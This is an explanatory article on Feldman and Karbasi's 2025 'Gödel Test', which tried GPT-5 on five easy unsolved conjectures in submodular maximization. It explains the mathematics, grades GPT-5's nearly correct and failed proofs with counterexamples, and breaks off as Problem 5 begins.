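# The Gödel Test: Feldman and Karbasi's 2025 trial of GPT-5 on easy unsolved conjectures

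## What the test asks and the mathematics behind it

The Gödel Test measures whether an AI system can correctly prove a conjecture that a trained person would find easy but that nobody has yet proved in print. Moran Feldman, a professor of computer science at the University of Haifa, and Amin Karbasi, who leads Cisco's AI group and is an adjunct professor at Stanford, proposed it in *Gödel Test: Can Large Language Models Solve Easy Conjectures?*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 22 September 2025. They tried it on GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, using five problems from submodular maximization, a branch of combinatorial optimization in which both publish. They checked the proofs by hand and judged three nearly correct and two wrong. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, since a January 2026 copy of Feldman's page on the bibliography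 site dblp lists no journal or conference version.

In the summer of 2025, AI companies announced strong results in mathematics competitions for school pupils and undergraduates. Competition problems have known solutions and are designed to be solvable in an hour or two. Feldman and Karbasi wanted to test conjectures in a more advanced field, with no existing solution for a model to reproduce. Their test requires a conjecture to be simple and its proof not to be directly available in the literature. They admit that both conditions are matters of judgment. For example, after reading GPT-5's failed attempt at Problem 5, they came to think that the proof was harder than they had supposed. Judging whether a proof is directly available is also difficult because all five problems grew out of published arguments, and somebody has to decide how different a new statement must be from an old one to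 count as new.

The Gödel Test uses conjectures that Feldman and Karbasi expected to have short, ordinary proofs. They do not explain the name. The test is unrelated to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern statements that a formal system can express but cannot prove.

Feldman and Karbasi take their standard from a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao. In September 2024 Tao tried o1, then OpenAI's newest model, on a problem in complex analysis. With many hints it reached a correct proof, but it did not find the key ideas by itself, and Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student." The phrase spread further than Tao liked. In *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math*, an October 2024 interview with Matteo Wong, he explained that the comparison was about help with the tedious steps of a research project and did not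 mean the model equaled a student in every respect. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on the company's site, reports that he told a conference in March 2026 that current models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, because they now save more time than they waste.

### Short prompts and no coaching

Feldman and Karbasi aimed for problems that a strong student in the area could solve within a day. For each one they wrote a short prompt and attached one or two papers that had given rise to the conjecture. They withheld the conjecture, so GPT-5 had to state a result as well as prove it. Its thinking times on Problems 2 to 5 ranged from under two minutes to just under twelve. They did not point out errors in its proofs or suggest better ideas. They checked each answer line by line and published the prompt, the reply and a list of faults, so that readers who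 know the field can dispute the marking.

Feldman and Karbasi withheld the conjectures from GPT-5, but the material they gave it revealed part of the answer. The prompt for Problem 1 named the algorithm to analyse and gave the form of the bound. The prompt for Problem 2 gave the form of the guarantee and left one expression for GPT-5 to fill in. For Problem 3, the attached paper contained the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. The prompt for Problem 5 quoted the known result for a simpler case and asked for an extension. Feldman also co-wrote a source paper for every problem except Problem 3. This makes him unusually well qualified to mark the answers, but it also means that the conjectures are the sort of next step that would occur to someone who had written the earlier paper. The prompts mostly required GPT-5 to adapt a proof it had been given.

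Feldman and Karbasi also prompted GPT-5 a second time on two problems. Its first answer to Problem 3 skipped so many steps that even experts would have struggled to follow it, so they asked for the full proof. On Problem 4 it only restated known results, so they asked for an algorithm whose guarantee improves smoothly with both parameters. They say they hoped the hint in that request would convey what they wanted, but neither follow-up pointed to a mistake.

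Feldman and Karbasi acknowledge that five problems can establish little. They tested one model in one field, and they call their findings indicative. They cannot guarantee that the conjectures were new, because a literature search could miss a proof that uses different terminology. They also suspect that GPT-5 would have done better with better prompts or a real conversation. Later tests have used more problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures and used the program Lean to check their proofs.

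### Two earlier experiments with GPT-5

Feldman and Karbasi cite two precedents, both only weeks old when they wrote. On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in convex optimization. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) later gave the full account. The bound concerns gradient descent, which minimizes a function f by repeatedly moving a step of size η against the slope. A constant L limits how fast the slope can change. The question was how small η must be for the decreases in f to shrink from step to step, so that f plotted against the step number is a convex curve. The first version of a recent paper had proved that η ≤ 1/L is enough and that anything above 1.75/L is too large. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked for a better condition under the same assumptions.

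After 17 minutes and 35 seconds GPT-5 Pro returned a proof for η ≤ 1.5/L. Write D for the decrease at one step, D′ for the decrease at the next, and Δ for the change in the gradient between them. The proof combines two standard inequalities for smooth convex functions to get

D − D′ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) · ‖Δ‖²,

and the right-hand side cannot be negative so long as η ≤ 3/(2L). Bubeck verified the argument and looked through the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web. This mattered because the human authors had already posted a second version of their paper with the optimal answer, 1.75/L. Bubeck accordingly files the episode under rediscovery, and reckons that some experts would have needed hours for the same improvement and most a few days. Internal OpenAI models that could think for a few hours later derived 1.75/L without seeing the paper at all.

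Bubeck could compare GPT-5 Pro's result with a known answer and see that it had come part of the way from 1 to 1.75. Feldman and Karbasi could compare GPT-5's results only with what they expected, and their expectation for Problem 2 turned out to be false.

Bubeck's post prompted the other precedent. In *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) asked GPT-5 to strengthen a theorem from their own specialty in probability. The theorem concerns sums of two random quantities of a particular kind, built from Gaussian noise and scaled to have variance 1. If the average fourth power of such a sum tends to 3, its value for the bell curve, the sum's distribution tends to the bell curve. The published version gave no rate for this convergence, so Diez and colleagues wanted to bound the remaining distance in terms of the fourth cumulant, which here is the average fourth power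 minus 3. They regarded the question as open only in the sense that nobody had looked at it.

The mathematicians got the bound they wanted, which is proportional to the square root of the fourth cumulant, but they had to guide GPT-5 to a correct proof. Its first answer had the right statement and the right tools but a wrong formula for a covariance. When asked to check the formula, it gave another wrong one. It found the source of the error and repaired the proof only after the mathematicians quoted the exact false equation. It needed similar guidance when they moved from Gaussian to Poisson noise. GPT-5 missed that a certain covariance can never be negative, and when they asked whether one of the attached papers might show this, it replied "short answer: no". When they then named the equation, (2.4), it immediately recognized that the paper did show this.

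Diez and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 had essentially carried out their prompts, and that checking and correcting its work had taken up time they had hoped to save. Their conclusion applies to September 2025, and Tao judged that six months later the balance had shifted toward saving time. Their experiment shows what GPT-5 could do with the help of an expert, who in both cases supplied the observation that rescued the result. Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5 no expert help before grading its proofs, so an error of the same size could make a proof fail their test.

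### Submodular functions and the greedy algorithm

All five problems are about choosing a good collection of things when each new thing is worth less the more one already has. Suppose there are three possible sites for radio masts and the budget allows two masts. Mast P would cover villages 1, 2 and 3, mast Q villages 4, 5 and 6, and mast R villages 2, 3, 4 and 5. With three candidates, one can try every pair, but choosing 10 sites out of 100 leaves about 17 trillion combinations, which is too many to try in practice.

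The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the allowed element that raises the value most. Here it takes R, which covers four villages. Adding P or Q then covers only one more village, for a total of five. The best choice is P and Q, which cover all six.

Write f(S) for the number of villages that a set S of masts covers. Mast P is worth 3 on its own but only 1 once R is standing, because R already reaches villages 2 and 3. A function f on sets is submodular if, for any two sets A and B,

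f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B).

With A = {P} and B = {R}, the left side is 3 + 4 = 7 and the right side is 5 + 0 = 5. To see that the inequality really expresses diminishing returns, take a small set S inside a larger set T, and an element u outside both. Apply the definition to S with u added and to T. Their union is T with u added and their intersection is S, and rearranging gives

f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T).

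So u adds at least as much to the small set as to the large one.

Coverage is also monotone, because putting up another mast never uncovers a village. Some submodular functions are not monotone. If the people at a party are split between two rooms, the number of friendships between people in different rooms is a submodular function of who is in the first room, but it drops back to zero once everybody is there. Non-monotone functions are harder to maximize, since an early choice can lower the value of the final set.

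When choosing at most k elements to maximize a nonnegative, monotone submodular function, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guaranteed share is its approximation ratio. GPT-5's answers repeatedly use variations on this short proof. Let the gap be the difference in value between a best set of k elements and greedy's current set S. By monotonicity, adding the whole best set to S would close the gap. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of its elements to S alone sum to at least the gap. At least one element would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and greedy's choice does no worse. Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, so after k rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, and (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is always less than 1/e.

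With two masts, the formula guarantees 1 − (1/2)², or 75%, which is 4.5 of the six villages. The greedy algorithm reached five. Its second pick halved the gap from 2 to 1, the minimum reduction the argument requires.

### Shoes, matroids and fractions

A left shoe alone may be worth 1 and a right shoe 1, but the pair 4. These values break the submodular inequality, since 1 + 1 is less than 4 + 0. In 2011, Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced a way to measure how far a function is from being submodular, in work on selecting a few useful variables out of many. A monotone function is γ-weakly submodular, for a number γ between 0 and 1, if for any sets A and B, the gains from adding each element of B to A separately sum to at least γ times the gain from adding all of B at once. The shoes add 1 + 1 = 2 separately and 4 as a pair, so the largest γ that works is 0.5. For monotone functions,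 γ = 1 is the same as ordinary submodularity.

If a hat that always adds 2 is available alongside the shoes and only two items can be chosen, greedy takes the hat and then a shoe, for a total of 3, and misses the pair of shoes worth 4. The earlier proof still works in a weaker form: the best single element is now guaranteed to close only γ/k of the gap in each round, so the overall guarantee falls to 1 − e^(−γ), about 39% for γ = 0.5. Problems 4 and 5 both concern weakly submodular functions. Problem 4 also loosens monotonicity, and several convenient facts about submodular functions no longer hold there.

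The limit on what one may choose can also change. A matroid is a rule about which sets are allowed, and it generalizes both "at most k elements" and "no linearly dependent vectors". The empty set must be allowed, as must every subset of an allowed set. Whenever one allowed set is larger than another, it must also be possible to add to the smaller set some element of the larger that it lacks and get another allowed set. For example, "at most one committee member from each department" is a matroid. Under a matroid, greedy still guarantees at least half of the best value for a monotone submodular function. Problem 2 uses a broader family of rules that includes matroids.

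Problem 5 imposes two matroids at once, and the combination need not be a matroid. One example is assigning workers to jobs, with at most one job per worker and at most one worker per job. Each rule alone defines a matroid. Suppose one plan sends Ann to job 2, and a larger plan sends Ann to job 1 and Ben to job 2. Neither assignment in the larger plan can be added to the smaller one, because Ann already has a job and job 2 is taken. Adding "Ann to job 2" to the larger plan requires removing both of its assignments, whereas with a single matroid, removing one element is always enough. GPT-5's proof for Problem 5 failed because of this difference.

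Problems 1 and 3 use vectors with entries between 0 and 1 instead of sets, so a solution can include 0.3 of an element. A DR-submodular function (DR stands for "diminishing returns") is the continuous counterpart of a submodular function. Raising one entry by a fixed amount never gains more when the entries are already higher. For example, if two alarms work independently with probabilities x and y, and a working alarm always detects a burglar, the chance that at least one detects the burglar is F(x, y) = x + y − xy. The slope of F in the x direction is 1 − y, so improving the first alarm helps less when the second is more reliable. F is concave along any line on which neither entry decreases. But along the line y = 1 − x, where one entry rises as the other falls, F becomes 1 − x + x², which is convex. Standard methods for concave functions therefore do not apply directly.

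The usual substitute is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which is essentially greedy in very small steps. It starts at the zero vector and runs for K rounds, where K is a large number. In each round it computes the slope of F in every direction, finds the allowed vector v that scores highest against those slopes, and adds v/K to the current point. The result is the average of K allowed vectors, so it is also allowed if the set of allowed vectors is convex. For monotone DR-submodular functions with F(0) = 0, the gap argument works with almost no changes, and the guarantee is again 1 − 1/e, minus an error that shrinks as K grows. In Problem 3, the function is weakened by a factor γ, as with the shoes, and the task is to find how that guarantee changes. In Problem 1, a non-monotone function is added to a monotone one, and the task is to find a bound that treats the two parts separately.

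## Problems 1 to 3: the nearly correct proofs

GPT-5's answers to Problems 1, 2 and 3 are nearly correct. The results hold, and a reader who knows the field can fix the small errors in the proofs without a new idea. How much credit each answer deserves depends partly on how much its result differs from the one in the source paper.

### Problem 1: a monotone part plus a non-monotone part

The task is to maximize F = G + H, where G and H are DR-submodular functions that never go below zero. G is monotone and H is not. The allowed vectors form a convex set that is also down-closed, which means that lowering some entries of an allowed vector (though never below zero) always gives another allowed vector. Writing o for the best allowed vector, Feldman and Karbasi expected the guarantee

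F(output) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(o) + (1/e) · H(o) − a small error.

GPT-5 reached the same bound after thinking for 2 minutes and 49 seconds. If G(o) = 60 and H(o) = 40, the bound is 37.9 + 14.7, or about 52.6. This is higher than the bound from treating F as a whole. F is itself a non-monotone DR-submodular function, so the same algorithm guarantees 1/e of F(o), which is only 36.8 here.

The algorithm comes from the source paper, *Submodular + Concave* (Mitra, Feldman and Karbasi, 2021), which used it to maximize the sum of a DR-submodular function and a concave one. It is a version of Frank–Wolfe that runs for 1/ε rounds, where ε is small. In each round, it multiplies the slope in each direction j by the room left in that entry, 1 − yⱼ, and finds the allowed vector s that has the largest dot product with the resulting vector. It then raises each entry yⱼ by ε(1 − yⱼ)sⱼ. Entries approach 1 more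 and more slowly, which limits the loss in H, since H may drop when entries are high.

The proof bounds the gain from one round. Because s scores at least as high as o, the round gains at least as much as a step aimed at o would, up to an error of order ε². F is concave along any direction in which no entry falls, so a step aimed at o gains at least ε(F(z) − F(y)), where z has the entries yⱼ + (1 − yⱼ)oⱼ. No entry of z is smaller than the matching entry of o, so G(z) ≥ G(o) because G is monotone.

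H needs more care, because z may overshoot o. After i rounds no entry of y exceeds θ = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁱ. A line drawn from o through z therefore stays inside the cube until it has gone at least 1/θ times as far as z. H is concave along this line and cannot be negative at the far end, so by the time the line reaches z, H has lost at most a fraction θ of its value at o. That leaves H(z) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁱ · H(o), and the gain in the next round satisfies

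F(yᵢ₊₁) − F(yᵢ) ≥ ε · [G(o) + (1 − ε)ⁱ · H(o) − F(yᵢ)] − ε²LD²,

where L limits how fast the slopes change and D is the length of the longest allowed vector.

If we ignore the error term and use the numbers above with ε = 0.1, the first round brings F to at least 0.1 × 100 = 10. The second adds at least 0.1 × (60 + 36 − 10) = 8.6, which brings the total to 18.6, and the third brings it to about 26.0. After ten rounds it is 54.6. Smaller steps lower this figure toward 52.6, but they also shrink the error term toward zero. In general, the share of G(o) after the last round is 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/ε), and the share of H(o) is (1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1).

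Feldman and Karbasi found three faults in GPT-5's version. It omitted the condition on directions that makes the concavity inequality true, although the direction used in the proof meets that condition. It attributed the bound on G(z) to DR-submodularity and non-negativity, but the bound also needs monotonicity. Finally, it justified both final shares with the inequality (1 − ε)^(1/ε) ≤ 1/e. That inequality works for G, where the term has a minus sign, but H needs a bound in the other direction, (1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1) ≥ 1/e. Both inequalities hold (at ε = 0.1, the left sides are 0.349 and 0.387, and 1/e ≈ 0.368), so the result is correct even though the reason given for H is wrong.

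Mitra and colleagues had given both inequalities correctly. They had also already proved the bound for H, since their key lemma covers a DR-submodular function whether or not it is monotone, and their table of results pairs 1 − 1/e for a monotone DR-submodular part with 1/e for a non-monotone concave part. GPT-5 had to make only the small but sound observation that the DR-submodular half of the lemma could be used for both functions at once.

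### Problem 2: the conjecture that was false

Problem 2 allows the algorithm to exceed its constraint by a limited amount. *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization* (Feldman and Kuhnle, 2025) studies such guarantees, called bicriteria because they have two numbers: the share of the best value that an algorithm reaches, and the factor by which its answer may exceed the constraint. If the constraint is "at most 10 masts", a factor of 3 permits 30 masts, but the result is still compared with the best set of 10. For other constraints, a union of three allowed sets always stays within a factor of 3. These guarantees are useful partly because many real limits are flexible, and a planner may want to know how much value a given overrun can add.

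The constraint here is a p-system. As with a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is allowed. If allowed sets are built from the same collection of elements until nothing more fits, they all end at the same size in a matroid. In a p-system, the largest may be up to p times as large as the smallest. The job assignments from the previous section form a 2-system, since one plan is full after a single assignment and the other holds two.

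For matroids, Feldman and Kuhnle had shown that repeated greedy passes reach 1 − ε of the best value with a factor of ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Feldman and Karbasi conjectured that for p-systems the same algorithm needs a factor of only ⌈logₚ₊₁(1/ε)⌉. After 2 minutes and 57 seconds of reasoning, GPT-5 proved a different bound, in which the logarithm has base 1 + 1/p.

Its algorithm runs greedy once and keeps the resulting allowed set. It then runs greedy again from scratch, counting only what each element adds to everything kept so far, and repeats. The proof rests on a fact from the 1970s, which *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) also cites: on a p-system, one greedy pass reaches at least 1/(p + 1) of the best value of a monotone submodular function. The value that a set adds to the elements already kept is again a monotone submodular function, so the fact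 applies to every pass. The best allowed set would add at least the whole remaining gap. Each pass therefore closes at least 1/(p + 1) of the gap and leaves at most p/(p + 1). After ℓ passes the gap is at most

(p/(p + 1))^ℓ · f(OPT),

where f(OPT) is the best value. This falls to ε · f(OPT) or less once ℓ reaches ⌈log₁₊₁/ₚ(1/ε)⌉. For p = 2 and ε = 0.1, five passes leave up to 13.2% of the best value uncovered and six leave at most 8.8%, so GPT-5's bound is 6. The conjectured bound is 3.

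The conjectured formula would be right if each pass left only 1/(p + 1) of the gap, but GPT-5's formula is based on each pass closing that fraction. The two formulas agree in the known case of a matroid, where p = 1, because closing half the gap leaves half. Feldman and Karbasi do not explain where their formula came from, but they may have generalized it from this case. They agree that GPT-5's answer makes more sense, because the overrun should grow with p, and under their formula it shrinks.

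Their abstract says GPT-5's guarantee refuted the conjecture, but a proof that six passes suffice does not show that three are too few. Feldman and Karbasi print no counterexample, but Ann and Ben can be used to construct one. Suppose sending Ann to job 2 is worth 1.1, sending Ann to job 1 and Ben to job 2 are worth 1 each, and the values add up. The best plan is worth 2. With p = 2 and ε = 1/3, log₃ 3 = 1, so the conjecture implies that a single greedy pass reaches two thirds of the best value, or about 1.33. Greedy takes the assignment worth 1.1, after which nothing else fits, and it stops at 55% of the best value. The conjecture is therefore false for this algorithm.

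No efficient algorithm can achieve the conjectured guarantee in general. A hardness theorem by Feldman and Kuhnle implies that, when the rule is "at most k elements" and the answer must obey it exactly, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%. This rule is a matroid, and every matroid is also a 2-system, because the definition of a 2-system only sets an upper limit on how much sizes may differ. At ε = 1/3 the conjecture would require 67%. The paper attached to the prompt contained enough to rule out the conjecture, although neither GPT-5 nor Feldman and Karbasi made the connection in print.

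The slips in GPT-5's proof are minor. To finish, it wrote a chain of inequalities:

(p/(p + 1))^ℓ ≤ e^(−ℓ/(p+1)) ≤ ε.

For p = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives four passes. The left-hand term is then 0.0625, which is below 0.1, but the middle term is e⁻², about 0.135, so the second inequality fails. Deleting the middle term repairs the proof. GPT-5 also misjudged its own result in the closing notes. It compared Feldman and Kuhnle's matroid case with a looser form of its own bound, ⌈2 ln(1/ε)⌉, which is 5 at ε = 0.1, and treated their bound of 4 as an improvement. Its exact formula also gives 4, from the same algorithm.

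The prompt had asked for a factor as small as possible. GPT-5 called its guarantee "tight-in-spirit" but did not prove that a smaller factor is impossible, and for matroids a more elaborate method in the attached paper already does better, with a factor of 3 at ε = 0.1. The type of argument was not new either. *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) repeats greedy passes over a matroid and applies the known one-pass guarantee to the value still to be gained, just as GPT-5 did. Replacing one half by 1/(p + 1) in that argument gives GPT-5's theorem. The 2017 paper was not among the attachments, and GPT-5's answer does not show whether the argument was in its training data or it worked the argument out independently.

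### Problem 3: one changed line

Problem 3 weakens the function. A monotone function F is γ-weakly DR-submodular if, whenever no entry of y is below the matching entry of x,

⟨y − x, ∇F(x)⟩ ≥ γ · [F(y) − F(x)].

The left-hand side is the gain that the slopes at x predict for a move to y. With diminishing returns, this prediction is at least as large as the true gain. Here it only has to be at least γ times the true gain. Feldman and Karbasi asked GPT-5 for an algorithm that approximately maximizes such a function over a convex set. They expected the Frank–Wolfe variant in the source paper to reach 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, or about 39% for γ = 0.5, which is the same guarantee as for greedy on weakly submodular set functions. GPT-5 named this algorithm and guarantee after 1 minute and 47 seconds.

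The source paper is by Bian, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues (2016), in *Guaranteed Non-convex Optimization*, who had proved 1 − 1/e for ordinary monotone DR-submodular functions. Their proof turns on one inequality. If x is the current point, x* the best allowed point, and v the vector that the algorithm picks, then

⟨v, ∇F(x)⟩ ≥ F(x*) − F(x).

GPT-5's version has γ · [F(x*) − F(x)] on the right. To justify it, GPT-5 defined a vector y, each entry of which is the larger of the matching entries in x and x*. Monotonicity gives F(y) ≥ F(x*), so by the definition, the gain predicted from the slopes at x for the move from x to y is at least γ · [F(x*) − F(x)]. No entry of y − x exceeds the matching entry of x*, and the slopes of a monotone function are never negative, so x* scores at least as high against the slopes as y − x does. The algorithm picks the vector with the highest score, so v scores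 at least as high as x*.

Everything after this line carries over. With K rounds, each round closes a fraction γ/K of the gap, apart from an error of at most L/(2K²), and the final bound is

F(output) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · F(x*) − L/(2K).

Bian and colleagues had already allowed for an algorithm that finds v only approximately, with a score at least α times the highest possible, and proved a guarantee of 1 − e^(−α). In GPT-5's inequality, γ appears exactly where α does in theirs. GPT-5 itself described its result as the old theorem with α replaced by αγ.

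Feldman and Karbasi judged the first answer correct in general, despite its skipped steps. It used the phrase "value factor" instead of the standard "approximation ratio", and it referred to "Algorithm 1 + Theorem 1" without making clear whose they were. They then prompted GPT-5 to "Provide the full proof", and it thought for another 4 minutes and 32 seconds. The new answer derived every inequality above and followed the source more closely. The first answer had used equal steps throughout, as the final bound requires. The second let the step size vary, as Bian and colleagues do, and made the steps equal only at the end. It assumed only in some places that the steps add up to 1.

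The second answer also contained small errors. GPT-5 inferred F(0) = 0 from F being non-negative, which implies only F(0) ≥ 0, though that is all the proof needs. It also confused the property in the prompt with an older, similarly named one that Bian and colleagues call weak DR.

GPT-5 assumed in both answers that the allowed set is down-closed, although the prompt had said only that it is convex. The proof for Problem 1 needs this assumption, because the cautious steps produce a vector that lies below an average of allowed vectors, and only down-closedness guarantees that such a vector is allowed. In Problem 3 the output is an average of allowed vectors, so convexity is enough. Requiring the entries to add up to at least 1, for instance, gives a set that is convex but not down-closed. GPT-5's theorem for Problem 3, as stated, does not cover this set, but its proof does if the steps are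 equal. Feldman and Karbasi note that some published papers, including work by Bian and colleagues, make the same needless assumption.

Problem 3 also illustrates the differing terminology that worried Feldman and Karbasi. *From Linear to Linearizable Optimization* (2024) studies "γ-weakly up-concave" functions, which appear to be the class in the prompt under another name. This does not mean that the paper contains the same guarantee.

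### Shortcuts, copying and originality

Feldman and Karbasi call GPT-5's way of adapting proofs "somewhat lazy". It tended to skip steps that carry over unchanged from the source, and it kept the source's structure even when a simpler one would have worked. In Problem 1, it kept a symbol from Mitra and colleagues that takes one value for monotone functions and another for non-monotone ones, although the prompt specified which function was monotone and which was not. Feldman and Karbasi compare GPT-5 to a person who saves effort by not repeating familiar arguments. The attached papers may have encouraged this, but Feldman and Karbasi did not test GPT-5 on these problems without them.

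GPT-5's copying weakened a result only in Problem 3, where an inherited assumption narrowed the theorem. Elsewhere it mostly made the proofs harder to check. Asking for more detail fixed the omissions in Problem 3 but made the copying worse. Such omissions were typical of GPT-5's written proofs in 2025. By contrast, in August 2026 the two best models in *OEIS Open* resolved 43 to 44% of a random sample of open conjectures in Lean, which rejects any proof with missing steps.

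A proof can be "nearly correct", in that it needs little repair, and still add very little to its source. A specialist with the attached papers open could have obtained the results of Problems 1 and 3 by reusing a lemma or changing a constant. But the Gödel Test requires nothing harder, and many published papers also consist of such routine extensions. Someone still has to check that the old proof works after the change, and GPT-5 did most of that work in a few minutes.

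Problem 2 is the best evidence for something more. GPT-5 was given no target formula, and it found the right one where Feldman and Karbasi, both experts, had written down a wrong one. But the right formula follows in a line or two from the standard guarantee for a single greedy pass, and they would presumably have found it as soon as they tried to prove their conjecture.

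## Problems 4 and 5: the proofs that failed

Unlike in the first three problems, the change that the prompt asked for in Problems 4 and 5 invalidates some steps in the source papers' proofs, but GPT-5 used those steps anyway.

### Problem 4: functions that are almost monotone

Problem 4 loosens two properties at once. In the first source paper, *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022), Mualem and Feldman measured how close a function is to monotone. A function f is m-monotone, for a number m between 0 and 1, if f(T) ≥ m · f(S) whenever T contains S. With m = 0.8, adding elements never reduces the value by more than a fifth. Ordinary monotonicity is m = 1, and m = 0 allows any nonnegative function.

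The other source paper, Santiago and Yoshida's *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020), extended weak submodularity to functions whose value can fall as elements are added. The rule with γ stays the same for gains. If adding several elements together lowers the value, their separate losses may sum to at most 1/γ times the joint loss.

The task is to choose at most k elements when f is both m-monotone and γ-weakly submodular. Both papers analyse versions of a random greedy algorithm. In each round, the algorithm lists the k elements with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. The list can include dummy elements with zero gain, so the algorithm never has to add an element that lowers f. Any particular element is added with probability at most 1/k per round, which limits the damage from an element that looks good now but would ruin the best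 set.

GPT-5's first answer took 2 minutes and 52 seconds and only listed guarantees for special cases. After Feldman and Karbasi asked for one that improves smoothly with m and γ, GPT-5 thought for 11 minutes and 44 seconds and claimed that random greedy reaches at least this share of the best value:

m · (1 − e^(−γ)) + (1 − m) · γ/e.

The formula looks right because it agrees with known results in three special cases. At m = 1 it becomes 1 − e^(−γ), the guarantee for monotone weakly submodular functions. At γ = 1 it becomes m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e, which Mualem and Feldman had proved for submodular functions. At m = 0 it becomes γ/e, and GPT-5 matched this to a theorem by Santiago and Yoshida.

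The match at m = 0 is a mistake. That theorem covers a narrower class of functions, in which separate losses never sum to more than the joint loss. For the functions in the prompt, Santiago and Yoshida proved only γe^(−1/γ). At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.07, while γ/e is about 0.18. GPT-5 had already made this error in its first answer, where Feldman and Karbasi accepted it as a known result. When they reviewed the second answer, they did list the missing factor 1/γ that causes the error.

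### A counterexample with six elements

Feldman and Karbasi show that the proof is wrong but do not say whether the bound is false. It is false for this algorithm. Suppose a café can book at most three acts from a choice of three musicians and three jukeboxes. One musician is worth 1, two are worth 4 and three are worth 9. A jukebox drowns out everything else, so any selection that includes one is worth exactly 1.01.

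This function has γ = 1/3. The musicians add a total of 3 separately and 9 together. Adding any one jukebox to the trio lowers the value by 7.99, and so does adding all three, so the separate losses sum to three times the joint loss, the most that γ = 1/3 permits. The value can fall from 9 to 1.01, so m is about 0.11.

In the first round, the jukeboxes have the three largest gains. Random greedy adds one of them, and no later addition can raise the value. It ends with 1.01 out of a possible 9, or 11.2%, which is below the 14.1% minimum given by GPT-5's formula. It is also below the γ/e of the first answer, which would be 12.3%.

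The example also shows how the main error arises. GPT-5 used a lemma from Mualem and Feldman about adding a random set D to a fixed set O. If each element is in D with probability at most q, then O keeps at least a share 1 − (1 − m)q of its value on average. After one round each jukebox is in the solution with probability 1/3, so by the lemma the trio should be worth at least 6.3 on average, but it is worth 1.01.

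This could not happen with a submodular function, because the separate losses would sum to no more than the joint loss. If three jukeboxes together reduced the trio's value by 7.99, each alone would reduce it by at most a third of that on average. Under weak submodularity, each jukebox alone can cause the whole loss. GPT-5 stated the lemma for submodular functions, then applied it to a function that is only weakly submodular.

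### Two further slips in the algebra

To turn the lemma into a gain per round, GPT-5 used an expression of the form min{γx, x}, where x is m times the best value minus the algorithm's average value so far. It then replaced the minimum with γx. This is harmless when x is positive. But at x = −1 and γ = 0.5, the minimum is −1 and γx is −0.5, so the replacement gives a larger gain than the proof has established. x becomes negative once the algorithm's average value exceeds m times the best value, and when m = 0, any positive average is enough.

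GPT-5's reason for the replacement was that the dummy elements prevent any round from losing value. But x accounts for only part of a round's gain, and it can be negative even when the total gain is not.

GPT-5 made its last error when adding up the rounds. Each round's contribution should be multiplied by 1 − γ/k for every later round, because value already gained leaves a smaller gap to close. GPT-5 dropped these factors from the part of the sum that carries 1 − m, although it wrote that it had dropped them from the part that carries m. Removing a factor below 1 makes a number larger, which is not a valid step in proving a lower bound. With γ = 0.5 and many rounds, the coefficient of 1 − m rises from about 0.24 to 0.32. GPT-5 then replaced every remaining term with the smallest one, which lowers the coefficient to 0.18, below the correct value. The error therefore invalidates the detailed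 formula in GPT-5's theorem, but would not by itself invalidate the simplified formula.

The serious errors are in the lemma and the minimum, and both disappear in two of the limiting cases where GPT-5 compared its formula with known results. At γ = 1 the function is submodular, so the lemma holds, and γx equals x. At m = 1 adding elements cannot lower the function's value, so the lemma is trivially true, and x cannot be negative. Only the comparison at m = 0 could have exposed the problem, but GPT-5 used the wrong theorem there.

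### The solution that Feldman and Karbasi expected

Feldman and Karbasi expected m to improve two quantities in Santiago and Yoshida's proof. They give no derivation, but a basic version takes a few lines. Santiago and Yoshida's proof tracks the value of the best set combined with the algorithm's current solution. Adding all k listed elements to this combination can remove at most its entire value, and the losses from adding each element separately sum to at most 1/γ times the loss from adding them all together. Adding one of these elements at random therefore reduces the value by at most a fraction 1/(γk) on average.

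If f is m-monotone, the k elements together destroy at most a share 1 − m, so the average cost falls to (1 − m)/(γk). The rest of the proof carries over. For large k the guarantee rises from γe^(−1/γ) to

γ · e^(−(1 − m)/γ),

as long as m is at most 1 − γ². For γ = 0.5 and m = 0.5, it rises from about 0.07 to 0.18. A sharper calculation would do better, but this already improves with m, as the conjecture required. Problem 4 was about as easy as the Gödel Test asks.

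### Problem 5: two matroids at once

The source paper for Problem 5 is *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* (2017), which Feldman and Karbasi wrote with Lin Chen. It gives an algorithm for monotone γ-weakly submodular functions under one matroid constraint that reaches (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) of the best value, or 1/9 for γ = 0.5. Feldman and Karbasi asked GPT-5 for an algorithm and a proof for two matroids. They expected the 2017 method to extend easily, with a worse ratio.

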